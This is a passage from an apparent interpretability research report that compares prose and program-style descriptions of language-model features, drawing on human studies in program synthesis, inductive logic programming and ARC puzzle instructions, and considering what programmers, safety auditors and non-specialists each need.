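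All the participants worked with language models at one company, and many probably knew ordinary regular expressions. The survey repeated the notation's definition on the question page, so participants did not have to remember it. They asked more questions about how to interpret the prose than about the patterns, which is encouraging for the notation, but people in other jobs might react differently.

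The features were also easier than usual. The researchers included only those for which both descriptions scored above 75% on detection, then checked by hand that the descriptions were accurate. This makes sense for comparing formats, but people who use labels in practice also encounter many wrong ones. The study can't show whether readers would doubt a wrong pattern sooner than a wrong sentence.

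The study also had no group that saw only the texts on which a feature fires, so it does not apply Michie's test. Websites such as Neuronpedia show these texts beside the labels. If people can work out most features from the texts alone, the choice between prose and patterns matters less than the scores suggest, but a good label of either kind is more valuable if they can't.

### Checking a program without reading it

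People can also learn what a program does by running it. Researchers in program synthesis have studied this because their systems often write programs for people who cannot read them. A user gives a few examples of the desired result, the system finds many programs that fit them, and the user then has to decide which one to trust.

*User Interaction Models for Disambiguation in Programming by Example* (Mayer, Soares and colleagues, 2015) compares two ways to help users choose among candidate programs. One showed the program, paraphrased in English, and let users browse alternatives for its parts. The other asked users about inputs on which the candidate programs disagreed. Both reduced errors without making people slower. Users found both useful and were slightly more confident in the results when the system asked questions. Because users browsed English paraphrases rather than raw code,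 the study compares a description in words with questions about cases.

In *Interpretable Program Synthesis*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2021) let users watch and guide the search for a regular expression. Eighteen people attempted three difficult tasks and succeeded significantly more often this way than with a leading system that hid its search. People who like effortful thinking tended to prefer a tree showing how the search proceeded, while others preferred a sample of the programs it had tried. People doing the same task may therefore want different amounts of detail.

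Users in both studies already know what the program should do. Nobody knows in advance what a feature detects, but explanations of it can be tested against the network. For example, the "p.m." feature could be explained by the regular expression from the start of this report or by a version that also accepts "PM". A computer can search a large collection of text for sentences on which the two disagree, such as "The call is at 4 PM." Running the network on that sentence shows which explanation is right about it.

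A person who cannot read the regular expression can still follow this test, in which they see a sentence, two predictions and the feature's actual response. After a few well-chosen sentences, they may understand the feature's limits better than someone who has read the code but misread a detail such as a backslash.

Even when people can run a program, reading it can reveal what it would do on inputs that nobody has thought to try, as long as it is short enough to follow. A programmer who sees `"ward" not in text.lower()` in a function knows that someone has added a special case. Someone who just runs the function on sentences will discover this only if one of them contains "ward".

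A language model can apply a prose description to chosen inputs, just as a computer can run a program on them, but a wrong prediction may then come from the model's mistake rather than an error in the description.

### What different readers need

A programmer can probably learn a rule from a short program without a prose translation. The students who read Prolog did so, and nearly all of them had failed to learn the same rule from examples. But they found recursion hard even in a few lines, and familiar names helped them. Some extracted programs have neither short definitions nor helpful names. For example, the unsimplified code that Michaud and colleagues extracted for adding up five numbers was full of unexplained constants, and a sentence about what it computes would save its reader a lot of work.

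A safety auditor has to sort through many labels and then decide whether to rely on a few of them. Short, uniform descriptions suit the sorting, and the 24 experts in the semantic regex study resemble the people who would do it. Deciding whether to rely on a label requires knowing where the feature stops firing. An auditor who misread "expected to" as the experts' colleague did would expect the feature to be inactive when it was responding strongly. With a program, the auditor could process 10,000 conversations, compare the program's predictions with the feature's activations, and read only the conversations where they differ. If they differ on 1%, that leaves 100 to read.

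None of these human studies applies directly when the auditor is a language model, as in *AuditBench*. A description that is too long for a person may work well for a model, and the judges in the circuit study preferred explanations that did not help people. A team that uses both kinds of auditor may need two versions of each label and would have to check that both versions pick out the same texts.

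Non-specialists are the hardest to advise because none of the ILP experiments gave code to people without programming experience. Muggleton and colleagues wrote in 2018 that they were running an experiment with such people, but with the programs translated into natural language. The online participants in the other experiments received words and pictures, which helped at one level of the island game, hurt at another, and otherwise made no significant difference to the main results.

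People can explain complicated rules to each other in words. Acquaviva, Pu and colleagues (2021), in *Communicating Natural Programs to Humans and Machines*, asked people to solve the coloured-grid puzzles of the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus. Those who found the rule wrote instructions for someone else, who saw the instructions and a new grid but not the original examples. The collection contains successful instructions for 88% of the 400 puzzles. Like programs, the instructions specify what to do, but they use a much wider range of concepts than a typical programming language offers. People also added remarks that no computer could execute, for instance to frame the problem or clarify a step.

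The people who wrote these instructions could imagine what a reader might misunderstand. An explainer model writes a feature label from a list of texts, often without information about how a person will read it. Its label may be fluent and still mislead readers the way the "p.m." description did. The puzzles also have exact answers, so a wrong grid reveals bad instructions, while someone who misunderstands a feature label may never find out.

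A non-specialist could test an explanation by typing sentences into a box that shows the feature's predicted and actual responses. People who choose their own sentences may try only ones that fit what they already believe, such as three different times followed by "p.m." The approach of Mayer and colleagues suggests a better design, in which the system proposes sentences for which plausible readings of the label lead to different predictions.
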